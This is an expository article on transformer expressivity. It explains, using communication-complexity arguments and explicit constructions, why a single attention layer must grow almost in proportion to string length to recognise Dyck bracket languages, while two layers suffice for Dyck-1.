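# Why recognising Dyck languages takes more than one transformer layer

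## Bracket strings, attention layers and what counts as recognition

A Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is a set of correctly nested bracket strings. Such languages matter whenever a program has to check that every bracket in an expression has a match. They also serve as a test for transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer with a single attention layer can decide whether a string of N brackets is correctly nested only if the layer's size grows almost in proportion to N, whereas a few stacked layers can do it with a size that grows like the logarithm of N. Stating this result exactly requires definitions of the languages, the layer, the task, and a two-player game from complexity theory.

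### The languages

Dyck-k is the set of strings over k types of bracket in which each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open and no bracket is left open at the end. With round and square brackets, `([])()` belongs to Dyck-2. The string `([)]` does not, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. The string `(()` fails because it leaves a bracket open. The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets but fails because its third symbol has nothing to close. The empty string belongs to Dyck-k.

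The standard check uses a stack, a pile of symbols that a program can add to or take from only at the top. Reading from left to right, the program puts each opening bracket on the stack. At each closing bracket, it takes off the top symbol and compares the two types. It accepts the string if every comparison succeeds and the stack is empty at the end. The height of the stack after each symbol is the nesting depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In `([{}])`, an example from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the nesting depth runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

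Dyck-(k, D) contains the strings of Dyck-k whose nesting depth never exceeds D, so `([{}])` belongs to Dyck-(3, 3) but not to Dyck-(3, 2). (Papers use different letters for the two numbers.) A pile that never holds more than D symbols has finitely many possible contents, so a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can do the checking. For Dyck-(2, 2) the pile has seven possible contents: empty, one of two single brackets, or one of four pairs. The automaton has a state for each of these and an eighth for strings that have already gone wrong. Without a depth limit, the pile can grow indefinitely, so no fixed number of states is enough.

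Dyck languages stand for nested structure in general because every context-free language, the kind that a grammar of nested phrases describes, can be built from one. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed in 1959 that this takes two steps: intersecting the Dyck language with a language that a finite automaton recognises, then replacing each symbol with a fixed string. Dyck languages with a depth limit are also of interest because clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep in natural sentences, as Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*.

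### One attention layer

A transformer layer turns a sequence of vectors into another sequence of the same length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out the steps in full. The model first maps each symbol to a vector, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the position, so a round bracket in third place gets a different vector from one in seventh. Three matrices then turn each resulting vector into a query, a key and a value.

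To compute the output at position i, the layer first scores every position j by taking the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output at i is the average of the values under these weights. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first position gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. If all the scores are equal, the layer computes a plain average, from which a model can compute what share of the brackets are opening ones.

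A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer combines their outputs, adds the vector that the position had on entering the layer, and passes the result through a feed-forward network. This network multiplies by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. It handles each position separately, so only attention moves information from one position to another.

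To give a yes-or-no answer, the model reduces the vector at the last position to one number and accepts the string if that number is above a threshold. Many language models let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. This restriction makes no difference to a single layer that answers at the last position, because that position can attend to the whole string either way.

With one layer, then, the last position receives information about the rest of the string only through a few weighted averages. The key and value at position j depend only on j and the symbol there, so the layer cannot compare the fifth symbol with the sixth, for example, before averaging them. A second layer could use the results of such comparisons, but a single layer has to average the raw symbols and leave any further processing to the feed-forward network.

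The amount of information that attention can pass along depends on the width m, which is the length of the vectors, the number of heads H, and the precision p, which is the number of bits in each coordinate. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) describes the product of these three numbers as the number of bits that one layer of attention can deliver to one position. A layer with 4 heads, vectors of length 64 and 16-bit numbers can deliver 4,096 bits, however long the string is. The product is not a parameter count, since the matrices alone have on the order of m² entries each, and it is a poor guide to running time.

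All of this describes soft attention. Theorists often study hard attention instead, in which a head picks the position with the highest score and returns only the value there. In the example above, the weights would become 1, 0 and 0. A variant averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. Hard attention is easier to reason about, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that only softmax attention is widely used in practice, and that soft attention tends to be more expressive. The one-layer bound applies to soft attention, so it does not depend on the simplification to hard attention.

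### Three tasks under one name

Whether a transformer can "handle" a Dyck language depends on what it has to output. Take the string `([])` and the language Dyck-(2, 2).

In recognition, the model receives the whole string and gives a single answer at the last position. It should accept `([])` and reject `([)]`. A recogniser has to be right on every string over the alphabet.

In next-symbol prediction the model states, at every position, which symbols may legally come next. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, define this set formally: a symbol is legal if some continuation after it completes a string of the language, and a special end marker is legal if the string so far is already complete. For `([])` the model must produce these sets:

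| String so far | Legal next symbols in Dyck-(2, 2) |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `(` `[` end |
| `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `([` | `]` |
| `([]` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `([])` | `(` `[` end |

The third row has one entry because the string has reached the nesting limit and the open square bracket must close first.

Generation uses the same table, but the model must assign probabilities to the symbols. Under the definition that Yao and colleagues adopt, a model generates a language if, for some fixed ε > 0, the language consists of exactly those strings in which every symbol gets a probability of at least ε, given the symbols before it. With ε at 0.2, the model must give `]` a probability of at least 0.2 after `([`, and every other symbol less. After `(`, it must give at least 0.2 to each of the three legal symbols and less than 0.2 to each of the two illegal ones, `]` and the end marker. Since no row of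 the table has more than three legal symbols, any ε up to one third is attainable in principle.

The string `([)]` shows the difference most clearly. A recogniser must reject it. A predictor has nothing left to get right once it names `]` as the only legal symbol after `([`, because the next symbol breaks the rule and later predictions do not count. Turning a predictor into a recogniser takes another layer, which checks that each symbol was in the set predicted one position earlier and that the end marker is legal at the last position, then combines these checks into one answer. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, make this point for state space models, a recurrent alternative to transformers, and Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, add a layer for the same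 purpose in a transformer construction. So a two-layer predictor yields a three-layer recogniser, and a proof that one layer cannot recognise a language does not by itself show that one layer cannot predict its next symbols.

The literature uses "recognize" loosely. In the 2020 paper just mentioned, a model can "recognize" a language when it predicts the next characters perfectly. Butoi and colleagues object that formal language theory is about recognisers, and that experiments on the other tasks resemble the theory only informally. For Dyck languages, the distinction affects the layer count. Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction generates Dyck-(k, D), while their construction for recognition uses hard attention and D + 1 layers.

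### A game for two players

The limit on one layer comes from communication complexity, which studies how much two people must tell each other to compute something together. Alice holds an input x, Bob holds an input y, and both want to know f(x, y). They agree beforehand on a protocol, which fixes who sends the next bit and how that bit depends on the sender's input and the bits already sent. Each can do unlimited computation, because only the exchanged bits are counted. *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (Leach, 2026) defines the communication complexity of f as the smallest number of bits that a protocol can use on its worst input while always giving the right answer.

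For a bracket string, the two inputs come from splitting the positions between Alice and Bob. The odd-even split of `([])` gives Alice `(` and `]` and Bob `[` and `)`, while a cut in the middle gives Alice `([` and Bob `])`. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) observe in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* that after a cut in the middle of a string from Dyck-(2, 2), Alice need only tell Bob which brackets are still open at the end of her half, and there are at most two. This shortcut is not available with the odd-even split.

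One way to prove that two players need a lot of communication to compute a function f is to find a large fooling set. This is a set of input pairs on which f always has the same value, but for any two of them, (x, y) and (x′, y′), f has a different value on at least one of the swapped pairs (x, y′) and (x′, y). The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain why such a set gives a lower bound. Suppose a protocol produced the same sequence of bits on (x, y) and (x′, y′). Each bit depends only on the sender's own input and the earlier bits, so the swapped pairs would also produce that sequence, and the players would give the same answer on all four pairs, which is wrong for at least one of them. Every pair in the fooling set therefore needs a different sequence. Since c bits allow at most 2^c sequences, the players must exchange at least log₂ of the size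 of the set in bits.

Equality and disjointness are two standard examples. In equality, Alice and Bob must decide whether they hold the same string of n bits. The pairs (x, x) form a fooling set because swapping inputs between two of them gives an unequal pair. For example, (00, 00) and (01, 01) give (00, 01). There are 2^n such pairs, so the players must exchange at least n bits. In disjointness, the players must decide whether their two subsets of {1, …, n} have no element in common. The fooling set pairs each subset S with its complement. If S and T differ, one contains an element that the other lacks, so either S overlaps the complement of T or T overlaps the complement of S. There are again 2^n pairs, so the same bound holds.

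Equality and disjointness each require exactly n + 1 bits of communication, as Leach shows. Inputs with the opposite answer need at least one more sequence of messages, which raises the lower bound from n to n + 1 bits. The players can achieve this bound if Alice sends her whole input and Bob replies with the answer. If they may use randomness and occasionally err, equality needs far fewer bits, but disjointness still needs a number linear in n. A transformer with fixed weights uses no randomness, so the deterministic bounds apply.

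Equality is a special case of bracket matching, as shown by strings with an opening bracket at every odd position and a closing bracket at every even one, such as `()[]()`. Under the odd-even split, Alice holds the opening brackets and Bob holds the closing ones. The string is correctly nested exactly when their two lists agree in type, entry by entry. This is equality on N/2 bits, so deciding correct nesting requires at least N/2 bits of communication. These strings nest only one deep, so the bound holds whether or not the language limits nesting depth, and whatever that limit is.

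### The exact claim

The game applies to transformers because two players who each have a copy of a one-layer model can compute its output by exchanging roughly H × m × (p + log N) bits, however the string is split between them. A model with small H, m and p would therefore give a protocol that needs few bits, and no such protocol exists for bracket strings.

The claim, then, is this. Let a transformer have one layer of soft attention with H heads, width m and p-bit numbers, and suppose it gives the right accept-or-reject answer on every string of even length N, for a Dyck language with at least two bracket types. Then

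H × m × (p + log N) ≥ c × N

for some constant c above zero that does not depend on N. Theorists usually let p grow like log N, since a vector of fixed length with fewer bits per number cannot even tell N positions apart. In that case H × m must grow at least like N / log N, which is what "almost in proportion to N" means. Nothing in the inequality restricts the feed-forward network. Bhattamishra and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, note that the bound survives arbitrary position encodings and an arbitrary function applied after attention.

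For any fixed length N, a large enough single layer can recognise Dyck languages. If it has N heads, the j-th head can put nearly all its weight on position j. The last position then holds a copy of every symbol, and a big enough feed-forward network can compute any yes-or-no function of them. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) includes the construction for arbitrary functions of bits. But a layer that works at length 100 does not work at every length. With H, m and p fixed, the left side of the inequality grows only like log N while the right side grows like N, so at some length the layer must misjudge at least one string. The bound does not determine how many strings it misjudges, and it excludes very little at lengths of a few hundred symbols. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that it does not reach the lengths in their experiments.

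Dyck languages are difficult for one layer even when nesting is bounded, although the difficulty is often wrongly attributed to unlimited nesting. The theorem by Bhattamishra and colleagues is about Dyck-(2, 2), where nesting stops at two, and the flat strings above already require linear communication.

The wording probably carries over from results on a different question, whether one fixed network with any number of layers can handle strings of every length, where the limit on nesting does matter. Yao and colleagues cite Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that no hard-attention network can recognise even Dyck-1, and show that limiting the nesting removes the obstacle. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares several theories of what transformers can compute. All those that apply predict that bounded nesting is easy, but they disagree about unbounded nesting. "Easy" there allows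 more than one layer, however. An automaton that reads a Dyck-(2, 2) string from left to right needs eight states, or three bits of memory, at any length, whereas a single attention layer that has to classify the string from averages taken all at once must grow almost as fast as the string.

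## One bracket type: what a single counting layer can and cannot do

With only one type of bracket, there are no types to match, so checking a string only requires counting. A string belongs to Dyck-1 if its nesting depth never drops below zero and ends at zero. One attention layer can count at every position, but it cannot combine the results from all positions into one answer.

### Nesting depth divided by position

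Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) gave explicit weights for a layer that counts. It has one head and vectors of length two. An opening bracket has the embedding (+1, −1) and a closing bracket has (−1, +1). There are no position encodings, so information about order comes only from masking, which stops each position from attending to later ones.

The matrix that produces the keys contains only zeros. Every score is therefore zero, and softmax gives each of the i visible positions the same weight, 1/i. The values are the embeddings themselves. The first coordinate of the output at position i is then

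(opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far) / i = nesting depth / i,

and the second coordinate is the same number with the opposite sign. For `(())()` the nesting depth runs 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, and this depth-to-length ratio runs 1, 1, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0.

Dividing the nesting depth by i doesn't change its sign, and next-symbol prediction for Dyck-1 depends only on that sign. An opening bracket is always legal. A closing bracket is legal if the depth is positive, and the end marker is legal if it is zero. After `(()` the ratio is 1/3, so the string may continue with either bracket but may not end. After `(())` the ratio is 0, so the string may end, but a closing bracket would be an error.

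The ratio does not determine the nesting depth, since it is 1 after `(`, `((` and `(((`. This does not matter in Dyck-1, but in Dyck-(1, 2) another opening bracket is legal after `(` and illegal after `((`. More layers do not help a model that has masking but no position encodings. In a run of opening brackets, every position starts with the same vector, and averaging identical vectors gives that vector again, so the positions stay identical through all layers. In the 2020 experiments, such models got 7.8 per cent of Dyck-(1, 2) strings right at the lengths used in training. Models with position encodings got 74.6 per cent right at those lengths, but only 3.1 per cent on longer strings.

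A marker at the start of the string removes the obstacle in principle. If the marker counts as 0, the layer outputs the nesting depth divided by i + 1. A second coordinate, set to 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere, averages to 1/(i + 1). *The Transformer Cookbook*, by Yang and colleagues, describes this technique. The nesting depth has reached the limit D exactly when the first output is D times the second, so one layer can also predict the legal next symbols of Dyck-(1, D).

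### Several counts at once

The same layer can keep a separate count for each of several bracket types. Shuffle-k is the language of strings over k bracket types in which the brackets of each type, read on their own, form a string in Dyck-1. Brackets of different types may cross, so `([)]` belongs to Shuffle-2 but not to Dyck-2. These languages are together called Shuffle-Dyck. The 2020 construction gives each type its own pair of coordinates, which takes vectors of length 2k. A closing bracket is legal if the ratio for its type is positive, and the end marker is legal if all the ratios are zero.

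Shuffle-2 has the same alphabet as Dyck-2 but is much easier. After both `([` and `[(`, the ratio is 1/2 for each bracket type, and in Shuffle-2 the same symbols are legal next. In Dyck-2, the only legal closing bracket is `]` after `([` and `)` after `[(`, so a model needs more than counts. Constructions for Dyck-k use further layers to find which bracket has to close.

To see whether models learn to count in this way, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers on next-symbol prediction. For Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2 they used 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested on 2,000 strings in each of three length ranges. All the strings belonged to the language. At every position the model gave each possible next symbol a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 marked the symbol as legal. A string counted as correct only if the model identified exactly the right set of legal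 symbols at every position.

This scoring is harsh. A model that is right at 99 per cent of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 37 per cent of 100-symbol strings right. A model that always gives the same answer scores near zero, whereas it would score 50 per cent in an accept-or-reject test with equal numbers of valid and invalid strings.

On Dyck-1, models with masking and no position encodings scored 100 per cent in all three ranges. The results for Shuffle-2, in per cent, depended heavily on how the model received information about position:

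| Position information | Up to 50 symbols | 52–100 | 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Absolute position encodings | 100 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| Relative position encodings | 100 | 51.6 | 3.8 |

The likely reason is that longer strings contain positions whose encodings did not appear in training. A model that only averages does not have this problem. Each figure is the mean of the five best results from a search over about 160 training configurations, so the table shows what these models can learn, and a typical training run may do worse. The search included models with more than one layer, but the paper reports that one layer with one head was enough to generalise well on Shuffle-Dyck.

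The trained models also resembled the handwritten one. In the smallest model that generalised well on Shuffle-2, the attention weights were nearly uniform, and the values for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. The attention layer's output correlated with the depth-to-length ratios at about 0.99.

### Collecting the violations

Recognition requires more than next-symbol prediction. The valid string `()(())` and the invalid string `())(()` each have three opening and three closing brackets, so the ratio at the last position is 0 in both. The ratio of −1/3 at the third position of the second string shows that it is invalid. A next-symbol predictor produces an output at that position, but a recogniser answers only at the last position, which in a single layer cannot read the ratios computed at other positions.

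Without position encodings, a single layer gives the same answer to both strings, whatever its weights, width or precision. Both strings end in a closing bracket, so the query at the last position is the same. The keys and values are also the same, only in a different order, and a weighted average does not depend on order. This argument no longer works if the layer has position encodings, and proving that a small single layer still fails then requires a communication bound.

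Building on the 2020 construction, Yang and colleagues worked out how a second layer can collect the evidence. Their recogniser uses vectors of length four, uniform attention and masking, but no position encodings. The first coordinate holds +1 or −1, depending on the bracket, and the other three start at zero.

The first attention layer writes the running balance, B(i)/i, into the second coordinate. Here B(i) is the nesting depth at position i. The feed-forward network then computes E(i) = ReLU(−B(i)/i), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E(i) is positive if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to position i, and zero otherwise. The second attention layer averages E over positions up to i to give T(i). At the last position n, the string is valid if B(n)/n and T(n) are both zero.

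For the valid string `()(())` the numbers are:

| | `(` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B(i)/i | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 0 |
| E(i) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T(i) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For `())(()` they are:

| | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B(i)/i | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| E(i) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T(i) | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 | 1/15 | 1/18 |

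The first string ends with the pair (0, 0) and the second with (0, 1/18), so only the first string passes. The string `(()(()` leaves two brackets open, so it ends with (1/3, 0) and fails because the first number is not zero.

The ReLU between the two averages is essential. If the second layer averaged the running balances directly, the positive ones would hide the negative one in a string like `())(()`, where the balances add up to 13/15. Once ReLU has removed the positive balances, all the remaining signals have the same sign, so later positions can dilute a violation but not cancel it.

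Yang and colleagues also say that transformers learn to simulate this algorithm in practice, citing the 2020 experiments. Those experiments support the claim only for the first layer. The analysis found the depth-to-length ratio in models that predicted the next symbol, and such models can use the ratio directly, without collecting violations.

Wang, Wang and Kang (2026), in *An Algebra of Transformers*, formally verified the two-layer construction. They treat each operation of the network as an action in a process algebra, a set of rules for reasoning about systems that act in sequence or in parallel. No E(i) is negative, so their average is zero only if each is zero, which means the balance never went negative. The final pair is therefore (0, 0) if and only if the string is valid. The theorem covers non-empty strings and exact real numbers, and it leaves the test for zero outside the network.

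### How small the signals get

That test gets harder as the string grows, because the signals shrink. If the final balance is not zero, B(n)/n is at least 1/n in absolute value. The signal for a violation can be smaller. A position j where the balance is −1 produces a signal of 1/j, which is at least 1/n, and the second average divides this by n, so T(n) can be as small as 1/n². Among strings with a final balance of zero, the hardest to reject are those whose balance drops below zero just before the end. In `()())(`, the balance drops to −1 at the fifth position and T(6) is 1/30. For a similar string of 1,000 symbols, T(1,000) is about one in a million.

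If the model stores numbers with 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest step is 1/65,536, or 1/256², so the smallest violations may round to zero in strings longer than about 256 symbols. Distinguishing 1/n² from zero in this fixed-point format takes about 2 log₂ n binary digits, which is 14 for 100 symbols and 20 for 1,000. The one-layer bound usually assumes the same logarithmic growth in precision. With that precision, two layers with one head each and vectors of length four recognise Dyck-1, while a single layer has to grow almost as fast as the string.

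For the final decision, no fixed cut-off above zero separates valid from invalid strings at every length, because 1/n² eventually falls below it. Yang and colleagues therefore offer two versions. In one, the weights do not depend on the length, and something outside the network checks whether the two numbers are exactly zero. In the other, the designer fixes a maximum length N and builds the check from ReLU functions. One function falls from 1 at zero to 0 at a distance of 1/N, and another rises from 0 at zero to 1 at 1/N². The second has a slope of N², which is a million when N is 1,000.

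This check does not need the additional layer they suggest, because the second layer's feed-forward network is otherwise unused and can compute both functions. Subtracting the second function from the first gives 1 for valid strings and 0 or −1 for the rest, so the recogniser still has two layers.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) gives another way to handle small signals. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count symbols up to a position and compare the counts. Its program for Dyck-1 checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and that the number of positions at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones is zero. The second check nests one count inside another. For a class of masked transformers without position encodings, the paper proves that k layers recognise exactly the languages that have C-RASP programs with counts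 nested at most k deep, provided that a start marker precedes the string. The Dyck-1 program therefore yields a two-layer recogniser with fixed weights for strings of every length.

These transformers can use a fixed number of bits, despite the need for growing precision, partly because they round downwards. An average of −1/n then becomes the nearest negative number in the format, however large n is, so a violation never disappears. The growing precision is still needed in the sums inside attention, which grow with n and which the model does not round. If it rounded everything, the attention weights would become zero beyond some length.

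None of these constructions shows that training will find the weights. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of examples needed to learn the Dyck-1 program, but for an idealised learner that draws random weights until they fit all the examples.

### A symbol that cancels everything before it

Dyck-1 is easy for a single-layer predictor because every bracket keeps its effect on the count for the rest of the string. Reset-Dyck-1, which Bhattamishra and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a third symbol, `#`, that cancels everything before it. A string is valid if it contains a `#` and the part after the last one belongs to Dyck-1. So `)#()` is valid, because the reset cancels the stray bracket, and `#)()` is not.

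One masked layer without position encodings cannot tell these two strings apart. They contain the same symbols and end in the same symbol, so the last position computes the same average for both. The general proof, Lemma C.3 of the 2020 paper, likewise moves the reset from the middle of a string to its front.

This time the layer also fails at next-symbol prediction. Either string can still be extended to a valid one, since a later `#` would cancel any mistake. But the end marker is legal after `)#()` and illegal after `#)()`, so a layer that gives the same output for both must get one of them wrong.

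The cause lies in what `#` can contribute to the average. In a single layer its key and value depend only on the symbol. To cancel the brackets before it, its contribution would have to change with the number of those brackets. In a second layer it can, because the first has already given the position of the `#` a summary of what came before. The paper does not write down weights for a two-layer solution, but training found one that worked almost perfectly. These are the percentages of strings with every position right:

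| Model | Training lengths | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, masking only | 45.1 | 38.9 |
| Two layers, masking only | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| One layer, position encodings | 55.8 | 37.9 |
| Two layers, position encodings | 100.0 | 99.6 |

Lemma C.3 explains only the first row. With position encodings, a `#` in second place has a different vector from a `#` in first place, so the layer can treat `)#()` and `#)()` differently. The poor scores in the third row are an experimental result for small models, whose vectors had at most 32 numbers in the main search. A recogniser for Reset-Dyck-1 can also recognise Dyck-1 if a `#` is put in front of each string, so the lower bound on the size of a single layer that recognises Dyck-1 also applies to Reset-Dyck-1.

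Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, found the same pattern in a different kind of attention. Linear attention drops the softmax, so a layer can store the past as a running sum in a fixed-size matrix. Each new symbol adds to the matrix without removing anything. Scored at every position in the same way, a single linear-attention layer reached 100 per cent on Dyck-1 at both training and longer lengths, but 44.5 and 41.1 per cent, respectively, on Reset-Dyck-1.

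They then changed how the layer writes to the matrix. Under the delta rule, the layer first looks up what the matrix returns for the new key and then corrects that entry towards the new value, so what it writes depends on what came before. With this change, a single layer scored 100 per cent on Reset-Dyck-1 at both lengths. Adding a second layer is therefore only one possible remedy. Ordinary softmax attention has no memory to overwrite, so the dependence on earlier symbols has to come from a lower layer.

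## Simulating one attention layer with a short exchange of messages

The one-layer bound depends on the claim that Alice and Bob can compute a layer's output by exchanging few bits, however they split the string. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that 3mH(p + log N) bits are enough for a layer with width m, H heads and p-bit numbers.

### The protocol

Both players have a copy of the model. They know its weights and position encodings in advance and lack only each other's symbols. In the odd-even split of a string of even length, Bob holds the last symbol, which is where the model gives its answer. The players proceed as follows:

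1. Bob sends Alice the vector at the last position. Both can now compute the query there, and each can score every position they hold.
2. For one head, each player sends the other the largest score on their own side. The larger of the two is M, the largest score in the whole string.
3. Each player subtracts M from their scores, exponentiates the results and adds them up. They exchange the two sums, Z_A and Z_B, whose total Z is the softmax denominator.
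4. Each player divides their exponentials by Z to get the attention weights, multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. They exchange these two partial sums, U_A and U_B, and add them to get the head's output.

The players repeat steps 2 to 4 for every head. Each player then combines the heads' outputs, adds the vector at the last position, applies the feed-forward network and checks the threshold, without exchanging any more messages.

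Take the string `([])` and a head whose values have two coordinates. The first is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The second is +1 for a round bracket and −1 for a square one. The scores here are made up:

| | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob |
| Score | 100 | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| exp(score − 102) | 0.135 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.368 |
| Weight | 0.087 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.237 |
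| Value | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Alice sends 100 as her largest score and Bob sends 102, so M is 102. Alice's exponentials add up to 0.185 and Bob's to 1.368, so Z is 1.553. Alice's weighted sum is (0.055, 0.055) and Bob's is (0.407, −0.407). The total, (0.462, −0.352), is the output the head would produce from the whole string.

### Why subtract the largest score, and why any split works

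Without step 2, the numbers could become too large to send. The exponential of 100, for example, is about 2.7 × 10^43, which takes 145 binary digits to write. If all the scores are very negative, every exponential could round to zero, which would make the denominator zero. Subtracting M from every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each weight by the same factor, so the weights do not change. The largest exponential is then 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1, so Z is between 1 and N. Each partial denominator therefore fits into p + log N bits. Practical implementations of softmax subtract the maximum for the same reason.

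The players must subtract the same M. If Alice instead subtracted her own maximum, 100 in the example, her exponentials would be too large relative to Bob's by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

The positions can be split between the two players in any way, because attention only adds up contributions from separate positions. The contribution of position j depends on j, the symbol there, the last symbol and the shared numbers M and Z. The player who holds position j can therefore compute its contribution, whether that player's positions form one block or alternate with the other's.

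Rounding could make this simulation inaccurate, and even a tiny difference in the output might turn an acceptance into a rejection. In the fixed-point format that Bhattamishra and colleagues use, the order in which non-negative numbers are added does not affect their sum, so the players get the same denominator as the model. In formats where the order matters, a similar protocol works if the summation uses log N extra bits and rounds only at the end.

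### Adding up the bits

The table gives the cost of each step, assuming that the vectors at each position also have length m. The last column is for one head, width 64, 16-bit numbers and strings of 1,024 symbols:

| Message | Bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last position | mp, once | 1,024 |
| Largest scores | 2p per head | 32 |
| Partial denominators | 2(p + log N) per head | 52 |
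| Partial weighted sums | 4mp per head | 4,096 |

The weighted sums require the most communication because each player sends m coordinates, and the product of a p-bit weight and a p-bit value takes 2p bits.

The example adds up to 5,204 bits, but the formula 3mH(p + log N) gives only 4,992, so the constant 3 is not quite right in general. With one head, the four steps use 5mp + 4p + 2 log N bits, which stays within the formula only if p is at most about 1.5 log N. With many heads, the bits of the first message are spread over all of them, and the limit rises to about 3 log N.

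The theorem is easy to repair. If only Bob needs the answer, only Alice has to send her weighted sum, which reduces the example to 3,156 bits. The stated formula then holds for this width and length up to a precision of 475 bits, and Bob can report the answer with one more bit. Alternatively, with a constant of 6, the formula holds at every precision as long as the vectors have at least four coordinates. The lower bound on transformers depends only on the order of growth, which is the same in every version.

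At 1,024 symbols, the protocol uses more bits than the 1,024 Alice would need to send all 512 of her brackets at two bits each. But the number of bits it uses hardly grows with the length of the string. For the same layer, it uses 5,224 bits at 2^20 symbols, about a million. Checking flat strings such as `()[]()` requires the players to exchange at least N/2 bits, which is 524,288 at that length. Therefore, no choice of weights lets a layer of this size classify all such strings correctly.

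Bob doesn't have to send mp bits for the vector at the last position either. There are four kinds of bracket, so he can identify the last symbol with two bits, and Alice can look up its vector in her copy of the model.

### What the bound restricts

The bound holds for any position encodings and any feed-forward network because the players in the protocol can compute both from their copies of the model. For the same reason, it holds for any weights, even if they differ from one string length to the next. Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position, do not affect the bound.

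*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds on the product of width, heads and precision never show that a given number of heads is too few regardless of width and precision.

No bound of this kind could show that, because a single number of high precision can hold the whole string. Let the brackets `(`, `)`, `[` and `]` stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the value at position j be the digit there divided by 4^j. Uniform attention over `([])` then returns a quarter of the base-4 fraction 0.0231, and an unrestricted feed-forward network can recover every bracket from it. For N symbols this takes one head, vectors of length one and about 2N + log N bits of precision. A layer with precision of order log N can instead spread the digits over about N / log N coordinates, each storing a block of about log N symbols. In both cases the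 product of width, heads and precision is proportional to N, so nobody can improve the lower bound by more than a constant factor without restricting the feed-forward network.

*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) settled a closely related case to within a single bit. For every p, one head whose values are single numbers can compare two strings of 2p − 1 bits using p-bit numbers, but not using (p − 1)-bit numbers. Comparing 15-bit strings, for example, takes 8-bit numbers. The strings can be nearly twice as long as the numbers because each head combines two sums, and the construction compares the first halves of the strings in the numerator and the second halves in the denominator. The result assumes a particular layout of the input, and that the first string, read as a binary number, is never larger than the second.

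They also trained one-layer models with two heads and vectors of length four to compare strings, then reduced the precision. On strings of 100 bits, where guessing scores 50 per cent, average accuracy was 95 per cent with 12-bit numbers, 94 with 8-bit, 71 with 6-bit and 59 with 4-bit. They calculated that the communication bound rules out a perfect model at 8 bits and below. The 94 per cent at 8 bits is consistent with this, because the bound rules out only perfect accuracy. Accuracy also varied a lot between the ten training runs, so the experiment supports the general trend more than the exact threshold.

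The method probably overestimates what realistic networks can do. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) notes that the lower bounds allow players to encode their inputs in the cleverest possible way, whereas an attention layer can send only particular sums. A practical layer may therefore fail on problems well within what the bound allows.

### Three earlier uses of the idea

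The method goes back to *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023). In one of their tasks, the model gets a list of N integers and has to decide for each entry whether it and two others add up to a multiple of a number M. They proved that a single layer can do this only if the product of width, heads and precision grows at least like N / log log N. A single layer can find pairs instead of triples with just one head, vectors of length three and precision that grows like log M.

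The proof encodes the disjointness problem in the list. The first entry is 0. For each possible element i, Alice writes i if her set contains it and 1 otherwise, while Bob writes M − i if his set contains it and 1 otherwise. The first entry belongs to a matching triple exactly when the two sets share an element i, because 0 + i + (M − i) = M. The players then simulate the layer much as above, but each holds one half of the list, and they send logarithms of the denominators instead of subtracting the largest score. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe their theorem as a slightly more general and formal version of this result.

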